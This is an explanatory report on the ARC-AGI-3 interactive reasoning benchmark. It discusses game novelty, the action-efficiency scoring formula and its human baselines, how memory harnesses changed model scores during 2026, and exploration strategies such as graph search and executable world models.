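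They also want ordinary people to find the games intuitive, because there are infinitely many possible games and most would be arbitrary. Finally, a benchmark should require many kinds of world model. Some games should involve other players, whose beliefs and intentions matter, and some should come with instructions or a demonstration. ARC-AGI-3 does well on hidden rules and learnability, but it covers only part of this range because it deliberately excludes language and teaching.

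Procedural generation, in which a program creates new levels from a set of rules, is the easiest way to produce endless variety. A generator for BP35 could produce millions of layouts by placing supports and blocks at random. The program that replays recorded human moves would fail on them, but a player who knew BP35's mechanisms would have nothing new to learn. Ying and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning benchmarks vary the starting positions or appearance in this way but keep the rules and goals the same. Such variation is a good test of whether a player can apply its knowledge to new situations within one game.

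A designer can get more novelty by changing the rules of a known game or combining two games. In noughts and crosses, for example, getting three in a row could lose the game instead of winning it. People can learn this version in seconds, but a player who recognises the board and plays the usual strategy will do badly. Researchers have made 120 variants of simple grid games by hand, which is a lot of work for games this small.

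*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) automates much of this work. The team started with about 7,500 entries from the top charts of Apple's App Store, plus popular games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews, and had a language model judge which were suitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote simplified versions of 100 games. Automated tests caught bugs, and a person played each game and asked for changes until it worked well. Human testers can also invent variants with new mechanisms. Each game took about 30 minutes to make. The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

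This approach can replace games as they become familiar, but it gives up some novelty. People rated the adaptations' mechanics as very similar to the originals', at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games. That similarity is a success for a project meant to sample the games people enjoy, but it also means that a player who knows the original, or has read about it, knows most of the rules. The models are also given a description of each game.

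Despite this familiarity, the models did poorly. Seven models from 2025 played each game for two minutes of game time, and the best averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The average is a geometric mean, which near-zero scores pull down sharply. A model that matched people on 60 games and scored near zero on the other 40 would average only 16%. Even so, the models mostly scored between 10% and 30% of the human level on the games where they made progress. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or learning a world model. All seven are older than the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

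A language model could also invent games that aren't based on popular ones. Ying and colleagues are wary of automating this entirely, because the games may be unplayable, lack meaningful structure or bear little relation to anything people do.

Copyright keeps existing commercial games out of public benchmarks, and the games run on many different systems. Most are also too fast for models that need seconds or minutes to choose a move. The greatest problem for a test of novelty is that fans have written walkthroughs of the popular games, which a model may have read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* but scored low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, so the test conditions,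 rather than what the model had read about Pokémon, caused much of the contrast.

### Familiarity with video games

Someone who has played many video games knows a lot about ARC-AGI-3 before the first move. They expect the arrow keys to move a figure, the game to get harder and mistakes to lose them lives. None of this is core knowledge, and a person who had never played a video game would have to discover it. Experienced players can also guess at the goals, since looking for a target and trying to match it is a good first guess in all three public preview games. According to ARC Prize's descriptions, the player has to carry a matching symbol to an object in LS20, reproduce a pattern in FT09 and bring levels to given heights in VC33.

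Part of the answer is that using old knowledge in a new place belongs to intelligence. Ying and colleagues distinguish between a model of one particular environment, $\Omega_1$, and more abstract knowledge, $\Omega_2$, that applies to many. A map of New York belongs to the first kind, and an understanding of physics, which is just as useful in any other city, to the second. With $e$ for the player's observations and only these two levels, their account becomes

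$$P(\Omega_1, \Omega_2 \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)\,P(\Omega_2).$$

The middle factor is how plausible a set of rules seems given general knowledge. No player could learn a game in a few hundred actions if every possible set of rules seemed equally plausible.

Experience can still give some players an advantage. In the BP35 layout, the wrong explanation (the click lifts the figure) and the right one (the upward pull does) both predict what the player sees, so the first click leaves their relative odds unchanged. A player who knows other games with reversed gravity might put those odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the pull, while a newcomer might put them at 1 to 3. Clicking a distant support would show both players which explanation is right, but the experienced player may skip that test, which would improve their score because ARC-AGI-3 counts actions.

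Liu and colleagues found that players seldom recognise a mechanism before triggering it, which suggests that such head starts are limited. But their figures don't measure how much familiarity helped players interpret a mechanism after seeing it, as it does in the BP35 example. Familiarity can also mislead. *Schema* describes an agent that assumed it could use certain stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, went back to a station it had already used up, and ran out of energy.

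The advantage matters less for comparing people with AI systems than for the claim that the benchmark measures general intelligence. Most people have played some games and frontier models have read about a great many, so both have some relevant experience. But all 135 games share a format that ARC Prize describes as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, so experience with it may be little help in an environment with chance events, other people or no final level.

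## Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs, compared with people, to complete a level the first time they see it. Skipping an experiment saves actions, so it can raise a player's score.

### Why ARC Prize counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four resources that a player uses in learning a game: data (the number of states explored), time, computation and risk. It then uses the number of actions in place of them all. ARC Prize gives three reasons. An agent that tries everything blindly needs more actions than one that forms a model and follows it. A player who takes fewer actions also meets fewer hazards, such as losing a life. And researchers can count actions the same way for people and programs.

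The measure dates from the 2025 preview. ARC Prize took the idea from work in cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's laboratory and from methods for finding shortest paths. It described efficiency as the rate at which a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy.

Players use some actions to explore and others to carry out a strategy, and the count includes both. It is therefore only a rough stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula. Suppose a level's solution takes 40 actions, and a person explores for 10 actions before carrying it out. An agent that explores for 30 takes 70 actions in total to the person's 50, or 1.4 times as many. If the solution takes five actions, the agent takes 35 and the person 15, so the agent takes about 2.3 times as many. The agent explored three times as much as the person in both cases, but it looks much less efficient on the short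 level.

The count leaves out thinking time, computation and money. An AI system can test thousands of moves in its own simulation of the game without affecting its score.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls the score RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency, pronounced "ray"). It isn't the percentage of games won, so it isn't comparable with scores on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, as The Decoder points out.

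The formulas below follow the official documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, in actions, and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent took. A level that the agent finishes scores

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. An agent that matches the baseline gets 1, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 0.25. Without a cap, one lucky shortcut could swamp everything else: finishing a 20-action level in two actions would score 100. An agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more than that earns nothing extra.

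The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it. The order doesn't matter when the cap is 1, but capping the ratio at 1.15 before squaring would let a level score 1.15², or about 1.32. The documentation limits a level's score to 1.15, so the equation here applies the cap after squaring.

The score for a game with $n$ levels is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l \in D} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

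where $D$ is the set of levels the agent finished. The first fraction is a weighted average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, because players can sometimes finish the early levels by luck. The second fraction is a completion cap. It prevents an agent from using extra credit on early levels to make up for later ones it never finished. The total score is the plain average of $E$ over all games.

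In this example, an agent plays a game with five levels and never finishes the last:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 36.7%. Without squaring, levels 2 and 4 would score 0.5 each and the total would be 46.7%. The completion cap is 10/15, or 66.7%, and has no effect here. If the agent had scored 1.15 on all four levels, the weighted average would be 76.7% and the cap would lower it to 66.7%.

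ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In the game VC33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used the total number of actions for the whole game, a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would outweigh anything that happened on level 1.

### What "humans score 100%" means

To set the baselines, ARC Prize ran test sessions several times a week in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.) Participants had no special training. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game but could restart a level. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.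 ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games looking for easy ones.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans score 100% means only that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. Participants got through about nine games per session, so the claim combines the successes of many people. The rule is also fairly lenient, since a game that only one person in ten could finish would still pass about a quarter of the time.

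In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of the game R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who played BP35 did. Another four completed eight of BP35's nine levels, which would earn them a score of at most 80%. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

### The baseline and the cut-off

The baseline for each level comes from the first-time players who completed it, ranked from fewest actions to most. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which is the middle player or, if there are two middle players, the one who took more actions. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-place player's action count.

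At launch, the second-best player set the baseline. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap on level scores from 1 to 1.15 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). It had found at least one level where a wrong guess early on could rule out the lowest action count, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others could not reach by skill. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would also score below 100%, even after easily beating it on all the others. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The second-best player still sets the baseline on levels that only two or three people completed.

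ARC Prize writes that an AI system that scores 100% has at least matched the median person's efficiency on every level. The new cap makes this claim slightly too strong. In the five-level example, an agent that earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels could take 47 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 40, and still score 100%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* lists the squaring and the level weights as added on 9 March 2026, so StochasticGoose's 12.58% score in the 2025 preview predates both.

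Official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people do, because frontier models are expensive to run. A level finished that slowly would score only about 0.04, so the agent loses little on that level, but it can't play the later ones. If an agent needed six times the human count on level 2 of a five-level game but would have matched people on the later levels, being stopped would lose it 80% of the game's score.

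### Objections to the square and the baseline

*momom2's shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum writer, objects that squaring the ratio punishes performance below the human level for no reason and makes the score informative only near that level. ARC Prize says it squares the ratio because an unsquared score would give half credit to an agent that took twice as many actions as people, making near-human play harder to distinguish from clearly worse play. The formula was modeled on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that doesn't square the ratio.

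Squaring can change which of two agents scores higher over a whole game, though not on a single level. Suppose one agent matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck, scoring 40%. Another finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions on each, scoring 25%. Without squaring, the second agent would lead by 50% to 40%. That order seems better for a test of learning, because the second agent has learned enough to finish the whole game.

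But squaring the ratio wasn't the main reason for the very low scores at launch. Because of the cut-off, an agent that finishes a level has a ratio of roughly 0.2 or more, so removing the square would multiply its score by about five at most. The top launch score of 0.5% would have been about 2.5% at most.

momom2 also criticises ARC Prize for setting the human score at 100% without analysing how typical people do, and estimates from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The data on the public games make this plausible. Five of those games had exactly ten players each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels every one of them completed. If all these players had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been 67%. Their real average must be lower, because some of them took more actions than the median.

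A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical participant achieves. ARC Prize can defend this demanding standard because it defines AGI by the skills that people can acquire, not by how an average person does in a short session. But an AI system that scores 60% may match or beat the average participant, so a score below 100% doesn't show that a system learns less efficiently than most people.

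The baseline is also noisy, as momom2 points out. The few people who complete a level may play almost perfectly in one game and waste many moves in another, so an agent can get different scores for the same skill. Averaging over 55 games reduces this problem. The payment scheme could also make the baseline too easy across games, because participants were paid for finishing games but not for using fewer actions. The launch prompt for AI models didn't ask them to use fewer actions either.

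### Uncounted computation

*ARC-AGI-3* treats the action count as a measure of all the resources it lists, but the score stays the same if a model uses ten times as much computation on each move. ARC Prize reports cost separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots each system's score against its cost and describes intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. Cost can also affect the score indirectly, because ARC Prize now limits the cost per game. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced the limit after Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 to run on the 55 semi-private games.

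A good argument for counting only actions is that they can be harder to undo than thoughts. A chemist with one sample of a rare substance would rather think for a day than waste it. In ARC-AGI-3, though, an action is a key press or a click. For a person who has 20 minutes and gets $5 for finishing, trying a move is often more sensible than thinking about it. A model without a time limit has less reason to try moves instead of thinking, so counting only actions favours the model.

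According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level in a run at maximum reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Blind search can't explain such low counts. RHAE barely reflects the size of this lead because it caps each level's score at 1.15, while a level finished in half the baseline number of actions would otherwise score 4.

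Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks. Astra's scores and total costs on the semi-private games were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The cost of running Astra fell with each step up in effort. ARC Prize explains that Astra finished games in fewer actions at the higher settings, which reduced the number of calls to the model and the total text it processed. In the Provider Adapter runs, the scores were too close to 100% to show much improvement, but the cost still fell by about a tenth between medium and maximum effort.

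People, however, would still be ahead of Astra if the benchmark counted dollars instead of actions. Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game. At about nine games per session, ARC Prize paid participants roughly $13 to $16 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. A participant's fee and an AI company's prices are different kinds of cost, but Astra was at least 15 times as expensive per game. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a participant's brain uses, at 20 watts, costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

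## Memory, and what counts as part of the agent

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and its runs cost less. The two harnesses differ in how much the model can remember from one move to the next, and researchers disagree about whether the benchmark should test that memory.

### How a model forgets

A frontier model's weights don't change while it plays. On every turn, the harness sends it text containing the instructions, some record of the game so far and the current frame. The model reasons, usually in text that the user never sees, and replies with an action. On the next turn it has only what the harness or the provider's software sends it again, so everything it has learned about the game has to be in that text or in files it can open.

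The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and frames fill it quickly. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so it needs at least 4,096 characters. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's official harness in July 2026 discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At most 42 frames fit within that limit, and they cover fewer moves if some moves produce animations. Claude Opus 4.7 took 37 actions to finish the first level of KA59. A player at that pace would start losing its earliest evidence soon after reaching the second level, even though later levels build on rules from the first.

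The same harness also discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes beside them. Suppose a BP35 player clicks a distant green support to check whether such clicks lift the figure. The next frame shows whether they do, but a player who sees only that it clicked a faraway square has to work out again what the result means, and may not think of the question at all. Similarly, a player who has worked out a twelve-move route has to find it again after the first move.

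Repeating this thinking every turn uses many more tokens. Let $r$ be the number of tokens a model uses to work out how the game behaves, and $c$ the number it then uses to choose a move. Over $n$ moves, a model that starts afresh every turn writes $n(r+c)$ tokens, while one that keeps its conclusions writes about $r+nc$. In an invented example with $r = 1{,}000$, $c = 200$ and $n = 200$, the totals are 240,000 and 41,000. OpenAI measured a similar reduction with GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote about a sixth as many tokens when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

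### Notes, summaries and searchable records

The simplest remedy is to let the model write notes. In its launch prompt, ARC Prize told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could add a reminder to its action. Around the start of June, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to explicitly invite such notes. A note such as "Clicking a green support removes it" takes up less than a hundredth of the space of one frame.

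But a model has to choose what to write down before it's clear what will be useful, and some of its notes may be wrong. On AutumnBench, Claude 4 Sonnet noted that the left key moved a blue cell to the right, when the cell was probably wandering on its own. Such a note doesn't show how weak the evidence was, so a model that reads it 50 turns later can't distinguish it from a correct one. Frieder's competition agent reduces this risk by recording rejected ideas as well as confirmed ones, in files that persist across context windows.

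With retained reasoning, the model doesn't have to choose which thoughts to keep. Its hidden reasoning stays in the conversation, so it can return to any earlier thought that still fits in the context window. With OpenAI's current API, the harness sends the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's software restores the reasoning that went with it. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. However, the retained reasoning also takes up space in the window.

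Compaction frees space in the context window by replacing a long history with a summary. The official harness instead used rolling truncation, which removes the oldest messages regardless of their content, so a player loses its earliest discoveries first. Truncation also keeps the window nearly full for most of a long game, which OpenAI notes can slightly impair a model's performance. Compaction leaves the window mostly empty and keeps the main conclusions, but it discards the details, including any that turn out to matter later.

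A harness can avoid that loss by storing every frame and action outside the context window and letting the model fetch what it needs. The model might retrieve one old frame to compare with the current one, or write a program that searches all of them. In a hypothetical game, an orange button sometimes does nothing, and a summary might record only that. Four levels later, the model hypothesizes that the turn number matters. It writes a few lines of code to list every click on the button and finds that the button worked on turns 12, 24 and 45 but failed on turns 17 and 40. The button may work only on turns divisible by three, which the model can test with one more click. A summary written before the model had this hypothesis would probably have left out the turn numbers.

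Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers in the 2026 ARC Prize competition with a design of this kind. It gives a model a complete history of its observations and actions, which the model searches with code. The Duke University harness from the launch tests, which Fox also worked on, lets a model write and run code while it plays. ARC Prize describes a similar competition entry, Tufa Labs' "The Duck", which turns the game's state into Python variables.

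Some systems add a second agent to watch over the first. NVIDIA (2026) describes Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), which combines persistent memory and coding tools with a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up software for its graphics chips, and AVO explored more than 500 directions on that task without manual intervention. To adapt AVO to ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation.

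### How ARC Prize changed its rules

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it decided to leave scores from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the aim was to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence used to design a system for one benchmark. The model should start out knowing nothing about the games, like a person walking into the testing centre.

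ARC Prize's main evidence was its early experiment with harnesses built around three of the public games. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the TR87 variant from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that the performance of such harnesses doesn't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't.

The two results only weakly support that conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had seen, so the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game. BP35 is also hard for people. The results are consistent with a harness that helps with some new games but not others. They also show that Opus 4.6 could do the reasoning the TR87 variant requires, even though it had scored 0% there on its own. ARC Prize drew the related conclusion that neither the frame format nor the programming interface was what limited models' performance.

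The rule also depended on where a company puts its software. ARC Prize tests whatever a provider offers through its general interface and can't see whether the provider uses tools behind that interface. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move behind the interface too. This had already happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first added the technique to existing models, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A memory feature could likewise go from being a forbidden harness to being part of the model without any change in how it works.

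In the spring, better memory did not seem to be enough. ARC Prize adapted the OpenClaw harness to play the public games with memory and the ability to run code. The harness scored 5.2% in May, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* (2026). The official record was 1.5% in June and rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. It also solved five games that no model had solved before, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports, and ARC Prize's team attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

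On 29 July, OpenAI published its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The context window was about the same size in both setups, so a larger window can't explain the gain. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48%, which makes 38.3% look much closer to ordinary human play than the official score suggested. OpenAI changed both settings and reported only their combined effect, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

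The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. Opus 5's is from the semi-private set, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. If the settings had multiplied that score by the same factor as on the other games, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. The official comparison may have been unfair to OpenAI, though. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

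ARC Prize first replied that its official scores use a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all users of its interface, but he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

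By the time it published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize was applying this distinction by reporting two scores. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter includes both features OpenAI had tested. The two answer "different evaluation questions", according to ARC Prize's testing policy. The Standard score compares models with the same simple form of memory, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from each company's model.

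### The verified scores

The following scores are all from the semi-private games. Before September, each model had only one official score, which appears in the Standard column. The dates from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
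|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Results* lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The model's Standard score is 81.2%, so the higher figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

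Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes this and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The top score with that harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so most of the progress since March doesn't depend on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's change to the prompt in June may account for a little of that progress.

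The choice of harness also changes which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 scores higher with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6.2's lead means little, because ARC Prize runs each test once and the Provider Adapter scores are all close to the maximum. The Standard scores are much further apart, but they probably reflect both how well a model learns and how well it takes notes. A model that writes most of its thinking in its visible reply will keep more of it than an equally capable model that thinks mostly in hidden text.

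Astra's Standard scores rose with reasoning effort, which suggests that thinking longer on each turn can partly make up for poor memory. But better memory helped far more. TNW reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. This is surprising if the gain comes from retained reasoning, since a model that does no hidden reasoning has little reasoning to retain. Compaction, or the text the model wrote in its replies, may have mattered more.

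TNW also gives ARC Prize's figures for the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. The runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. This comparison covers only cases that Astra solved even with the weaker memory, so the waste may well have been greater in the games it failed.

Outside developers have reported similar scores on the public games, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them. NVIDIA's AVO, running Claude Opus 5, scored 100% and finished all 183 levels, using 12% fewer actions than another agent system called VISTA. NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30%, but that figure matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so the comparison seems to mix two sets of games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result for the company's general-purpose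 software for building agents. Both results are evidence that good harnesses help, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents handle unfamiliar environments, because the public games had been online for months.

There is no reliable way to convert a public score into a semi-private one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones fit the description in *ARC-AGI-3*, but one model's scores are not enough to show which description is right.

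### A player with amnesia

Suppose Clara is excellent at puzzles but has severe amnesia. After each move in an ARC-AGI-3 game, she forgets everything that has happened since she sat down. She has only the current frame to go on, so she may press the same useless key 50 times, and she scores close to zero. Her score correctly predicts that she would struggle to learn a new job without help, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that she reasons badly.

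With a blank notebook, she could write down what each key does and read her notes before every move. If she then finishes the game, she has learned the rules herself, since everything in the notebook about the game comes from her own experiments. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a blank notebook adds nothing to her priors. This supports OpenAI's view that a test should allow a model to remember. ARC Prize's comparison with a person who walks into the testing centre also supports it, because the people who set the human baseline had intact memories.

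But the notebook doesn't make Clara equal to them. She has to predict which details she will need, and she loses any idea she doesn't write down. Another player with the same condition might reason less well but take better notes and beat her. A model in the Standard harness is in a similar situation.

Suppose, too, that a drug restores Clara's memory and that she takes it every working day. An employer who wants to know how quickly she learns should test her on the drug. A test without it would measure something else, which might still interest a doctor comparing several patients. The Provider Adapter is like the drug in this respect, since OpenAI's customers normally use its models with retained reasoning and compaction.

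ARC Prize's original objection applies best to a notebook that already has writing in it. Someone who has played similar games might have filled the first page with advice, such as that small coloured squares are often buttons and that a pattern in the corner may be the target. If Clara now wins, the person who wrote the advice deserves some of the credit. We could tell the two notebooks apart by having her use them for an unrelated task, such as learning to operate a laboratory machine. The blank pages would be as useful as before, while the advice about coloured squares would be worthless. Chollet distinguishes general-purpose settings from harnesses made for the benchmark in roughly this way, and OpenAI's two settings count as general-purpose, which he permits.

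Other kinds of help are harder to classify. Printed headings such as "objects", "rules" and "goal" would be useful for many tasks, but they also give Clara a way to organise her investigation. AVO's supervisor is like a friend who interrupts when she keeps repeating herself without making progress. The friend may know nothing about the game, but noticing that a plan has failed is part of what ARC Prize counts as planning and execution. Whether the friend counts as part of the agent depends on the test's purpose. A company that wants to automate a job can count the whole team, but a researcher studying Clara's own abilities has to exclude the friend.

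A searchable record of every frame does more than restore a normal memory. Few people could recall all 4,096 cells as they stood 200 moves ago, and the participants in ARC Prize's tests had no program to look them up. An agent with perfect recall can avoid repeating an experiment whose result a person would have forgotten, which saves actions and raises its score. Action counts for people and AI systems should therefore be compared with caution, but the advantage doesn't mean that the agent failed to learn the game. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness doesn't mean that it is unable to learn the other games, since it finished every semi-private game once it could keep its reasoning.

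## How agents explore and build a model

An agent can have a complete record of its past moves and still not know what to try next or what an untried action would do. Some agents for ARC-AGI-3 search almost blindly, while others write a simulator of the game as they play.

### Searching without learning the rules

StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%, learned only which actions change the picture. Its lead developer, Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, used a convolutional neural network, a type of network that detects local patterns in images. Each move added a training example consisting of a frame, an action, and whether the next frame looked different. The network learned from these examples to estimate how likely each action was to change the current frame, and the agent favoured actions with high estimates. ARC Prize classed the agent as "Smart Random".

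This helps most in games that the player controls by clicking, because clicks on most of the 4,096 cells usually do nothing. But an action can change the frame without bringing the player closer to winning. In BP35, for example, a figure can step left and right forever, changing the frame each time. And if an agent picks at random among six actions that all do something, it will find a particular ten-move solution about once in 60 million attempts.

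In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Rudakov, Shock and Cowley describe their entry, a program that also records the states it has visited. It does not train a network. It divides each frame into connected patches of one colour, treats each patch as a single click target, and sorts the patches into five priority levels by size, shape and colour so that it tries likely buttons first. It also masks anything that looks like a status bar, because a bar that counts down the remaining steps would otherwise make every frame look like a new state.

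Each masked frame becomes a node in a graph, and each action the agent tries becomes an edge to the frame that follows. The agent repeats this procedure:

1. If the current state has an untried action of high enough priority, try one at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
3. If the agent knows no route to such a state, accept actions one priority level lower and start again.

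With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, this method solved 19 levels of the six preview games, compared with nine for random play. In eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. It did worse in the official competition, where a bug made it reset the game repeatedly, finishing 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scoring 3.64%. An agent that had GPT-4.1 write code to play the games finished only five levels, but it used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%.

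The graph predicts the result of an action only if the agent has already taken it in that state. It therefore falls short of a world model, and the agent has to try every action in every state. Suppose a level has ten tiles, and clicking a tile switches it between two colours. The level has $2^{10}$ states with ten actions each, or 10,240 transitions. At the competition's limit of ten actions per second, trying them all takes at least 17 minutes. With 20 tiles there are about 21 million transitions, which take 24 days. A player who understands that a click switches one tile and knows the target pattern needs at most 20 clicks.

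Rudakov and colleagues report this problem from level 6 of FT09 and level 3 of LS20 onwards. Their program also merges states that differ only in a hidden variable, so its routes may lead to the wrong place.

### Writing the rules as a program

A rule covers states the agent has never visited, and an agent that writes its rules as code can run them to see where a plan would lead. Code of this kind is called an executable world model. The approach has a forerunner in theory-based reinforcement learning, which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described in 2021. Their agent builds a theory of a game's objects and rules, explores to improve the theory, and uses it to plan. (This is the work that inspired ARC Prize to count actions.)

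A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, can do something similar in ordinary Python. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes one of the first such systems for the benchmark, named baseline1. The loop in systems like this has six steps:

1. Encode the frame as a short list of objects and their properties.
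2. Write code that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
3. Compare the predictions with what happened.
4. Repair the code wherever they differ.
5. Search the model for a series of actions that reaches the goal.
6. Carry out the plan, and stop if a prediction fails.

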